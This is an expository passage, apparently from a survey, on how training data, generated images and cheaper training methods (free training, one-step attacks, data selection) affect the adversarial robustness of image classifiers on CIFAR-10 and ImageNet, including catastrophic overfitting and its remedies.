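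On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. Only SVHN was large enough to show both clean and robust accuracy levelling off, and clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images.

Some of this benefit may come from extra computation, since a larger dataset takes longer to process if the network sees each image equally often. Prach and Lampert held computation fixed, so when they cut the CIFAR-10 training set to a tenth of its size, they made ten times as many passes through it. Each doubling of the dataset still added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy. At that rate, ten times as many images would add about 17 points. Training longer on the same dataset raised accuracy much less, and the improvement leveled off.

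Their measure differs from the usual CIFAR-10 test in two ways. The attacker has an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, which on the 0 to 255 scale allows changing one pixel value by 36, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 each. The usual ℓ∞ limit allows a change of 8 to every value, which has an ℓ2 size of $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$, about twelve times as large.

The accuracies are also certified. Prach and Lampert used 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that altering an image never changes the list of output scores by more than the size of the alteration. The gap between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that size. With a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, a correct answer is safe if its score leads every other score by more than 0.2. Such networks do not need to train on attacked images, so the benefit of more data is not limited to adversarial training.

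The five-point rule cannot hold indefinitely. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together, certified accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as the dataset grew. It hardly rose when there was very little data, then gained a roughly constant amount with each doubling (the steep part of the curve, where CIFAR-10 lies), and flattened as it approached 100%.

Prach and Lampert do not know why each doubling adds about the same amount, but they offer two possible reasons. Suppose the network's answer for a test image depends mainly on the few training images most similar to it. The chance that the $n$-th training image joins those few is proportional to $1/n$. Going from $n$ to $2n$ images therefore changes the group of similar images about as much when $n$ is 1,000 as when it is 25,000:

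$$\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{2n}\approx \ln 2$$

The other reason is that the distance from a test image to the nearest training image shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. Prach and Lampert estimate that on CIFAR-10 it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/28}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. Doubling the dataset then brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance would take $2^{28}$, or about 270 million, times as many images. Both accounts assume that robust networks depend on similar examples, for which the evidence is suggestive at best. If they are right, though, improving robust accuracy with data alone will always take a great many images.

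Another result gives less hope that a better network design could replace data. Convolutional networks look for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, and this built-in knowledge gives them a large advantage in ordinary classification. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, plain networks without this feature did about as well once they had trained for long enough.

### Photographs with machine-made labels

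Photographs are easy to find on the internet, but labelling them takes human work. In 2019, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al.) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac et al.) showed that a robust classifier can learn from photographs that no person has labelled. Carmon's group took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to predict the labels, then used those predictions as the correct labels in robust training.

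This works because an ordinary classifier needs fewer examples than a robust one, so it can label images to train the robust one. In the worked example of the Gaussian model, a classifier made from one labelled example is easy to attack but almost never wrong on unaltered examples. It can label nine new ones almost perfectly, and averaging all ten gives a classifier that the same attacker can hardly ever fool, so one label is enough if the other nine examples are real.

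The labels are less reliable on real photographs. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench uses for comparison mislabels about 5% of test images, and it would presumably do worse on pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the unlabelled images, because the labelling network has no defence against attacks.

In the table of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench, the model from Carmon's group has 59.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 89.7% clean accuracy. The corresponding TRADES model, a somewhat larger network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, has 53.1% and 84.9%. Both accuracies are higher with the extra photographs, as one would expect if a shortage of data causes some of the trade-off between them.

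The gain was smaller for Alayrac's group, whose model had 56.0% robust accuracy on the 2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. Nine of the twelve best models on that leaderboard used extra data. The leaderboard also includes two networks of the same design from a single 2020 paper, which allow an unusually close comparison. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 57.1% robust accuracy, and the one also trained on extra photographs had 65.9%.

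### Generated images

CIFAR-10 came with millions of unlabelled images that closely resemble its own, but few organisations have a large stock of such images for their data. Others can make new images with a generative model. Most recent work uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. If the generator takes a class as input, that class serves as the image's label.

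In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues used generators trained only on the original training set and added up to 100 million of their images. Wang and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which used a newer diffusion model. RobustBench lists results for both with WideResNet-70-16, the same network design as in the 2020 comparison. (It is a large convolutional network, 70 layers deep and 16 times the basic width.)

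| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Photographs | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from a newer generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Training methods also changed between these papers, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the added images. But the rise of nearly nine points between the first two rows comes from a single paper, and the later models build on it without extra photographs.

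Generated images at first helped less than real ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, another paper from 2021, tried both with this network. Its model had 66.6% robust and 92.2% clean accuracy with extra photographs, but 64.2% and 88.5% with generated images. By 2023 the newer generator had closed the gap in both measures.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for different numbers of training images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A network of similar size trained with the method of Wang's group reached 64.0% with one million generated images and 67.3% with 20 million. The first million added almost nine points, and the next 19 million added just over three, or about 0.8 points per doubling. The network given 20 million images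 also trained for three times as many passes as the one given a million (2,400 against 800), so even this smaller gain is not due to images alone.

The generator matters at least as much as the number of images. RobustBench lists 63.4% accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10, a smaller version of the network in the table, trained with 100 million images from Gowal's group. Huang and colleagues list the same accuracy for the same design trained with one million images from Wang's group. The two groups also trained their networks differently, but that seems unlikely to account for a hundredfold difference in the number of images.

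Smaller networks benefit less from the same images. With Gowal's 100 million images, robust accuracy was 66.1% for the large network, 63.4% for the WideResNet-28-10 and 58.5% for a much smaller ResNet-18. Similarly, Prach and Lampert found that adding up to a million generated images to the training of their certified networks continued the upward trend they had measured on CIFAR-10, but the benefit eventually tailed off when the network stayed the same size. An organisation that can get generated images for free may still be unable to afford a network large enough to benefit fully from them.

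Extra images do not have to make each pass through the data longer. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme, also used by Gowal's group, in which each pass contains as many images as the original training set, drawn from real and generated images in a fixed ratio. With more generated images to draw from, the network trains on the same picture less often. The best results take a lot of computation because they require thousands of such passes with a big network.

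### Why can a generator help if it learned from the same images?

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 is trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so it is not obvious how its output can help, and in the Gaussian model it sometimes can't. Suppose a generator is trained on one labelled example. Its best estimate of the centre of class +1 is that example, including all the noise in it. It can produce a million new images, but their average will be the original example, so a classifier trained on them will be no more robust than one made from that example alone.

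A better generator could not get around this, because the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues covers every training method, including fitting a generator and then training on its images. Similarly, no generator could supply the missing entries of the random table in the No Free Robustness construction. Generated images can help only if real images have regularities that the generator learns but a classifier trained directly on the same images would miss.

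One possible reason extra images help is that the network sees each image less often. An adversarially trained network gradually memorises the attacked versions of its training images, and it has fewer chances to do so when most of the images are new. Huang and colleagues describe adding images from diffusion models as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Gowal and colleagues reported that even unrealistic images drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution can improve robustness, which fits this explanation better than one based on what the images show.

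A diffusion model may also learn more useful features than a classifier does. To remove noise from a picture, it has to represent the shapes and textures of whole objects, whereas a classifier can succeed by using a few faint patterns. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. Without any adversarial training, this classifier withstood small changes to images better than an ordinary network did, but much less well than robustly trained networks.

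Generated images may also help because they are easier to classify than real ones, as Hu and colleagues observed in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024). Huang and colleagues found a possible sign of this in trained networks. To keep 99% of its clean accuracy, a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone needed 14 principal components of its features, while one trained with generated images needed 11. Generated images therefore seem to concentrate the useful information in fewer directions. However, this is a small difference between a few networks, and it does not show that simpler features cause the extra robustness.

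None of these experiments separates the mechanisms well enough to show how much each contributes. Realism may also contribute, but Huang and colleagues doubt that it is the main reason. Siedel and colleagues found that generated images that scored much worse on a standard quality measure could still make classifiers more resistant to blur, noise and other accidental damage.

This uncertainty matters to anyone with a small dataset. The generators behind the CIFAR results learned from 50,000 images, so the results are weak evidence of what a generator could learn from a few hundred. It may just reproduce those images with minor variations, which would barely help the classifier.

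### Data hidden in generators and filters

Some results that appear to use only a small dataset depend indirectly on a much larger one. The clearest case is from Hu and colleagues, who trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 plus one million generated images. They reached 78.1% certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, compared with about 62% for Prach and Lampert's network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. But Prach and Lampert point out that Hu's team filtered the generated images with a model trained on 940 million images.

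A filter can pass on knowledge from its own training data just by selecting images. If it has learned what cats look like from millions of photographs, it can reject generated cats that a model trained on CIFAR-10 would accept. The robust classifier's training set then reflects those photographs without including them. That set has about 1.05 million images, but nearly a thousand times as many contributed to it.

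The generator can also bring in outside data. Siedel and colleagues added a million generated images to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images. Their generator was trained on full ImageNet, which has about 13 times as many images. This is a reasonable way to build a better classifier, but it doesn't show how well a classifier can do with only 100,000 images.

The CIFAR results of Wang's group are cleaner because, according to Huang and colleagues, the diffusion model used no real images beyond the original dataset. However, the group kept only the 20% of generated images that a scoring model rated highest, so one million training images required generating about five million. A complete account of the data would also include the scoring model's training data.

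RobustBench's leaderboard does not make these differences easy to see. Its extra-data column lists models trained on generated images as having used no extra data, and a note mentions the generated images. This is fair to a group whose generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, but it makes the column a poor guide to how much data robustness takes, because a model trained on 100 million generated images gets the same entry as one trained on none.

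### Training on a diffusion model's features

Huang and colleagues found a way to use a diffusion model for more than its pictures. During adversarial training, they encourage the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model. The classifier receives an attacked image $x'$, while the diffusion model receives the original image $x$ with a little random noise added. Training then minimises

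$$L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\,r(x)\big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $h(x')$ stands for the classifier's features and $r(x)$ for the diffusion model's. A small network $g$ translates between the two kinds of features. The cosine is close to 1 when they point in the same direction, and $\lambda$, which the team set to 1.2, determines how much this counts. The diffusion model never changes during training. Once training is over, nobody needs it or $g$ any longer, so the finished classifier costs no more to run.

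The method helped in every setting they report for CIFAR-10, here under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Generated images | Network | Without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 (a transformer) | 71.3% | 72.0% |

The features help most without generated images, which suggests that the features and the images supply some of the same information. The features alone don't replace the images, since they gave 57.7% robust accuracy, well below the 63.4% from a million generated images. The features had a larger effect on clean accuracy, which rose from 84.6% to 89.2% without generated images.

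A control experiment supports the idea that diffusion models learn something that classifiers miss. Huang and colleagues trained the same type of network as the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images, then used its features in place of the diffusion model's. With one million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.6%, lower than with no added features. Learning to remove the noise therefore seems to matter, since learning to classify noisy images was not enough.

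They also tried adversarially fine-tuning the diffusion model's own encoder as a classifier. Without generated images, it reached 55.8% robust accuracy and took 1.35 times as long per pass. Using the diffusion model as a teacher took less compute and worked better.

On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding four million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3%, and diffusion features raised it further to 56.4%. For a second network, the figures were 51.6%, 54.9% and 55.5%. These results also depend on hidden data, because both networks started from DINOv3, a family of models pre-trained on a very large collection of images. The results therefore apply to adapting a strong existing model and do not show what ImageNet and a generator could achieve by themselves.

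### The best published scores

In RobustBench's table of downloadable models, the network that Bartoldson's team trained on 300 million generated images has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at 73.7%, with 93.7% clean accuracy. MeanSparse, a modified network of the same design, is second, with 73.1% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, the highest robust accuracy was 75.3%, for a model with the same clean accuracy as MeanSparse. The difference most likely arises because RobustBench lists the lower figure when a tailored attack does better than AutoAttack.

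The newest entries in the table date from 2024. Huang and colleagues' best model would rank third, with 72.0% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy of 95.1% is higher than that of either model above it and slightly higher than the 94.8% of RobustBench's ordinary reference network, although newer ordinary networks do much better. With a smaller budget of 2/255, the model's robust accuracy is 91.7%.

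Siedel and colleagues note that all the top models on the leaderboard use generated images. Since 2020, these images have helped raise robust accuracy from 57.1% to 70.7% on the same network design, a much larger gain than from most changes to the training method.

That progress applies mainly to the attack used in training. Wang's group had trained its networks against ℓ∞ attacks, and Huang and colleagues also tested them against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images kept 70.3% accuracy. The much larger WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million, kept 69.8%, although it was more than three points better under the ℓ∞ attack. Training against ℓ2 attacks was far more effective than adding images. A network of the larger design that Wang's group trained this way reaches 85.0% at the same budget in RobustBench's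 separate ℓ2 ranking.

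## Why is each training step so expensive, and can it be made cheaper?

Adding millions of generated images makes adversarial training longer, and each image also takes many times as much computation as in ordinary training. Almost all of the extra computation comes from the attack. Since 2019, researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation the attack needs, but the fastest can leave a network with no robustness.

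### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network computes its output and the loss for a batch of images. In the backward pass, the program starts from the loss and works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each weight.

PGD needs a forward and a backward pass for every attack step, because the gradient changes as the image changes. With ten attack steps, plus one pass of each kind for the weight update, a training step takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes instead of one of each. Extra processors can process more images at once, but the ten steps for each image have to run in order.

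Papers report that adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes nine, ten or eleven times as much compute as ordinary training, depending on what they count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) counts every pair of forward and backward passes, so an attack with $K$ steps multiplies the compute by roughly $K+1$. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) counts only the passes for the attack, which gives a factor of $K$.

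The figure of nine from Bartoldson's team measures computation instead. A backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and calculates the gradient for the weights at each layer. If each of these jobs takes about as much computation as a forward pass, an ordinary training step takes as much as three forward passes. An attack step takes only as much as two, because it doesn't need the gradient for the weights. TRADES also runs the unaltered image through the network, with one forward pass before the attack and a forward and backward pass during the weight update.

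| What is counted | Ordinary step | Step with a ten-step attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of passes, attack only | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All pairs of passes | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Units of computation, plain PGD training | 3 | 20 + 3 = 23 | 7.7 |
| Units of computation, TRADES | 3 | 20 + 1 + 6 = 27 | 9 |

The last row gives exactly nine, though other ways of counting could produce the same number.

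Training with a seven-step attack should take 8 times as long as ordinary training if we count passes, and 5.7 times as long if we count computation. Measured times fall within this range. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took Shafahi and colleagues 780 minutes and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418, which is 6.9 times as long. In Wong and colleagues' experiments the multiple was almost exactly 8. Software may explain part of the difference, since a program that computes the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them runs the full backward pass every time.

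### Reusing gradients

A single backward pass can produce both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image. Standard adversarial training uses only one of them at a time. The "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues uses both:

1. The program adds the current perturbation to a batch of images and runs one forward and one backward pass.
2. It updates the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other.
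3. It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch, so that each image gets $m$ attack steps.
4. It moves to the next batch and starts from the perturbation left over from the last one.

Each attack step is as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 8, the perturbation of a pixel value starts at 0 and moves to +8 or −8. A step in the opposite direction brings it back to 0, so the perturbation only takes those three values.

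To keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training, the program makes $m$ times fewer epochs, or complete passes through the training images. With $m = 8$, for example, it makes 25 passes instead of 200. Repeating batches lowers clean accuracy, as Shafahi and colleagues confirmed by doing it in ordinary training, without any attack.

They compared the method with ordinary and seven-step training on CIFAR-10, using the same large network and a budget of 8/255:

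| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (twenty-step PGD) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

On CIFAR-100, free training with $m = 8$ beat seven-step training on both measures. On ImageNet at 4/255, free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 36.3% for training with a two-step attack, but two-step training took about three and a half times as long. Free training of a larger network closed most of the gap and was still faster than two-step training, taking 2.4 times as long as free training of the smaller network.

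Researchers still use the method. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to train the robust models in its experiments.

### One-step attacks with a random start

Free training still took about 13 hours on CIFAR-10, when people could already train good ordinary classifiers on it in minutes. Wong and colleagues brought adversarial training close to that speed with FGSM, the one-step attack that most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training.

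The attack starts at a random point in the permitted range, takes one step of 1.25 times the budget (10 for a budget of 8), and projects the result back into that range, as PGD does. Each training step then takes two forward and two backward passes.

The random start made an enormous difference. Wong and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with a strong version of PGD, which takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points, at a budget of 8/255:

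| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues overstate their results when they describe their method as being as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry's group reported in 2017, but Wong's own network, trained with seven-step PGD and the same modern techniques, was almost five points more robust. There is good evidence that the robustness their method did achieve is real, at least on MNIST. For small networks, they computed exact robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and it was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD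 training.

Much of the speed also came from elsewhere. Wong and colleagues used a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs needed, and half-precision arithmetic, which makes each one faster. They measured how long each method then took to reach 45% robust accuracy:

| Training method | Epochs | Pairs of passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 10 × 8 = 80 | 17.5 |
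| Free, $m = 8$ | 80 | 80 × 1 = 80 | 17.4 |
| One step, random start | 15 | 15 × 2 = 30 | 6.3 |

The 80 epochs of free training count every repetition, so the program goes through the dataset ten times. Free training no longer had any advantage over PGD, because both needed 80 pairs of passes per image. Mądry's original code, which trains a different network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Training time fell from there to 17.5 minutes without an attack that needed less computation, and the one-step attack then cut the time by a further factor of 2.8. An organisation that finds adversarial training too slow should therefore look at its training schedule and arithmetic before it weakens the attack.

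### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the one-step networks above have zero robust accuracy, a failure that Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero, even on the training images, while the network still withstands the one-step attack. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and removes only part of the robustness.

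Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving a CIFAR-10 network's weights every 25 to 100 batches. The network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between two consecutive per-epoch checks, and most of that fall took about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

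An ordinary training log doesn't show this collapse, and a weak test can even be misleading. After the collapse, Pan's network appeared to have 86% robust accuracy under a three-step attack. Anyone who trains with a one-step attack therefore has to test the network regularly with a stronger one.

The network collapses because it learns to defeat the particular attack instead of becoming robust. Without a random start, FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget, never by less, so the network can lower its training loss by classifying only those extreme points correctly. *SORA*, a 2026 paper by Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, describes a network trained at 8/255 that withstood a one-step attack of 6/255 but was fooled by one of 2/255. Once this happens, the training attack no longer finds changes that fool the network, which is then in effect training on ordinary images.

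Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues think that the training images need to cover the whole permitted range, and Teymourian and colleagues also blame a lack of variety in the attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that variety isn't crucial, and that a random start helps because it makes the change to each image smaller on average. FGSM treats the loss as rising in a straight line, which is more accurate over short distances.

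With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, a random start reduces the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value from 8 to about 7.1. With a step of 16, every value ends at the edge of the range wherever it started, so the change is always 8. This explains why the larger step failed in Wong and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the larger step also removes the variety.

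Training with a small fixed step is a better test of the two explanations. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that one-step training with a step of 4/255 did not collapse on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a short step can prevent collapse without any randomness. This is also consistent with the account of Teymourian and colleagues, who attribute the problem to fixed and relatively large steps. But a shorter step makes the attack weaker, and training against weaker attacks tends to produce less robust networks.

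A random start does not solve the problem at larger budgets. At a budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.2% robust accuracy for one-step training with a random start and 30.7% for training with a ten-step attack.

### Remedies, old and new

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which ends training when PGD accuracy on a small batch drops. This worked on one of Wong and colleagues' failed networks, but the network reached only 38.9% robust and 71.1% clean accuracy because training had ended early.

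Later methods try to prevent the collapse, and Teymourian and colleagues group them by approach. Some add more random noise to the starting point. Others add a penalty to the training loss when the gradient changes direction within the permitted range, or when the network's outputs for the original and attacked images differ too much. A third group adjusts the attack's step size during training.

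Another approach starts each attack from the perturbation found for the same image in an earlier epoch. This requires storing a perturbation for every image. At one byte per value, that takes about 154 megabytes for CIFAR-10, which is trivial, but nearly 200 gigabytes for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.

In a December 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin links the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse. Lin also argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all occur because networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly.

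Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient at the starting image with the gradient at the attacked image. If the loss rises in a nearly straight line, the two point in almost the same direction. In one run, their alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM. The comparison adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients.

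Their method, SORA, uses the same information to choose the attack step. Suppose that the slope of the loss along the attack direction falls to a fraction $v$ of its initial value over a distance $\alpha_0$. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}.$$

Beyond this distance the loss should start to fall, so a longer step would be counterproductive. The limit is $10\alpha_0$ when $v$ is 0.9 but only $2\alpha_0$ when $v$ is 0.5. SORA keeps a running average of $v$ and sets a maximum for $\alpha^*$. It then draws a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel value, which makes the attack both adaptive and varied. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse across datasets and network designs with the same settings. This matters because a fast method saves little time if every new dataset needs a long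 search for settings.

Pan's method keeps a running average of the weights during training, which usually stays robust when the current weights collapse. After each epoch, it checks accuracy under ten-step PGD and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped too far. Pan found that the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, while robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its initial value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

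The reset doesn't fix plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan combines the reset with a loss that penalises differences between the outputs for original and attacked images. With this loss, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it. The method reached 50.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.2%, slightly above the multi-step method used for comparison, with about half the compute.

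*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents a remedy that needs less compute. It changes the shape of the one-step attack according to the gradient and uses only 2% more compute than plain one-step training. The method was designed to work without random noise. A variant that restores the noise and adds a consistency term reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

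These results make one-step training a reasonable choice for someone with little computing power, though they are well below the 73.7% that Bartoldson's team reached with a much larger network and 300 million generated images.

### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save time is to run the full attack on fewer images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch and train on the rest unaltered. Their main rule favours images close to the boundary between two classes. It uses the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and gives each image the weight

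$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{margin}(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation budget. The program draws images at random in proportion to these weights. An image with a margin of 0.5 has about ten times the weight of one with a margin of 5. Because the formula ignores the sign of the margin, the program also seldom attacks images that the network gets badly wrong. For the first two epochs, when the margins mean little, it chooses images uniformly at random.

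Their second rule compares each image's gradient with the average gradient of the batch and favours images whose gradient points in a similar direction. On CIFAR-10, the margin rule did much better:

| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (forty-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| Random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
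| All | 78.7% | 38.0% |

The margin rule appears to lose no robustness, while the gradient rule loses almost six points, but there are reasons to doubt these numbers. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network should have close to zero accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255, as it did in Shafahi and colleagues' tests, so 11.6% suggests the attack was weak. The network trained on fully attacked batches also had unusually low robust accuracy, since Rice's group got 48.6% under ten-step PGD even after robust overfitting. Ye and colleagues say they evaluated their networks with AutoAttack but report no AutoAttack results.

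The saving was also smaller than the nearly twofold reduction Ye and colleagues claim. Training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes. The method should take 3.75 pairs of forward and backward passes per image (one for training on the unaltered image, 2.5 on average for the attack and 0.25 for training on the attacked images), compared with 11 when every image is attacked. Selection and other overheads presumably took up much of the time that fewer passes saved.

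An earlier method, Subset Adversarial Training, chooses which images to attack by how uncertain an ordinary network is about them. Ye and colleagues point out that this requires training an ordinary network first, and that the network's uncertainty estimates may be unreliable.

Coreset methods go further by leaving some images out of training for a while. A coreset is a small subset, usually with a weight for each image, chosen so that its total gradient is close to that of the whole dataset. Its images must complement one another, whereas Ye and colleagues' gradient rule evaluates each image separately and may pick many similar ones. If the coreset contained a quarter of the images and the program attacked every image in it, training would take 2.75 pairs of passes per image in the full dataset, plus the computation needed to choose the subset. The program has to choose a new subset from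 time to time because the gradients change as the network learns.

Someone still has to collect the full dataset, because the program selects the coreset from it. At the rate Prach and Lampert measured on CIFAR-10, training on the same random quarter of the data throughout would lower certified accuracy by about ten points. A well-chosen subset should lower it less, especially if the program replaces the subset regularly.

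Training can also skip the attack early on, when the network has not yet learned to classify ordinary images. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on unaltered images for the first 20 of 100 epochs. This cut training time by about 17%, close to the 18% expected from counting passes for a ten-step attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 36.2%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 70.2% to 73.0%. The method worked best when ordinary training made up 10% to 30% of the total.

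The networks in these comparisons were also weak. Wang and colleagues' TRADES network had 19.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the larger TRADES network on RobustBench has 53.1%. The idea is simple enough to be worth trying, but it may help a well-tuned training program less.

### Hardware for ImageNet

A CIFAR-10 experiment fits on one graphics processor (GPU), but ImageNet has about 26 times as many images, and each image, at 224 by 224 pixels, has 49 times as many values. One epoch on ImageNet therefore involves more than a thousand times as much image data.

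The first robust ImageNet models required large clusters. Shafahi and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues (2019) used 128 V100 GPUs to train against a 30-step attack, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Another group used 53 P100 GPUs. Both groups trained against targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. This is harder than causing any mistake, so the two groups' robust accuracies are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

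The shortcuts brought ImageNet within reach of a single machine:

| Training method | Budget | GPUs | Hours | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step PGD (Shafahi and colleagues) | 4/255 | 4 P100 | 174 | 36.3% |
| Free, $m = 4$ (Shafahi and colleagues) | 4/255 | 4 P100 | 50 | 31.8% |
| One step, random start (Wong and colleagues) | 4/255 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 12 | 30.2% |
| One step, random start (Wong and colleagues) | 2/255 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 12 | 43.4% |

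All four rows use ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network. Wong and colleagues also saved time by starting with images of 160 by 160 pixels and using larger ones later. The hours are only roughly comparable because the GPUs differ.

The strongest ImageNet models are generally trained with a few attack steps instead of one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four high-performing models, all trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 images, their robust accuracies under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for Swin-L, a large transformer. Three steps take four pairs of passes instead of 11. Using so few steps is probably less of a compromise than it would be on CIFAR-10, because the perturbation budget is smaller and the attack has less distance to cover.

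But training the best models still took a lot of compute, even with the shorter attack. Three of the four models trained for 300 epochs, or about 1.6 billion pairs of passes. Wong and colleagues' 15 epochs of one-step training took about 39 million, a fortieth as many, on a much smaller network.

Web-scale adversarial training relies on similar ways to save compute. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that extends adversarial training to very large transformers and huge collections of web images. AdvXL trains mostly on smaller images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger attacks.

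### Cheaper steps still need the same images

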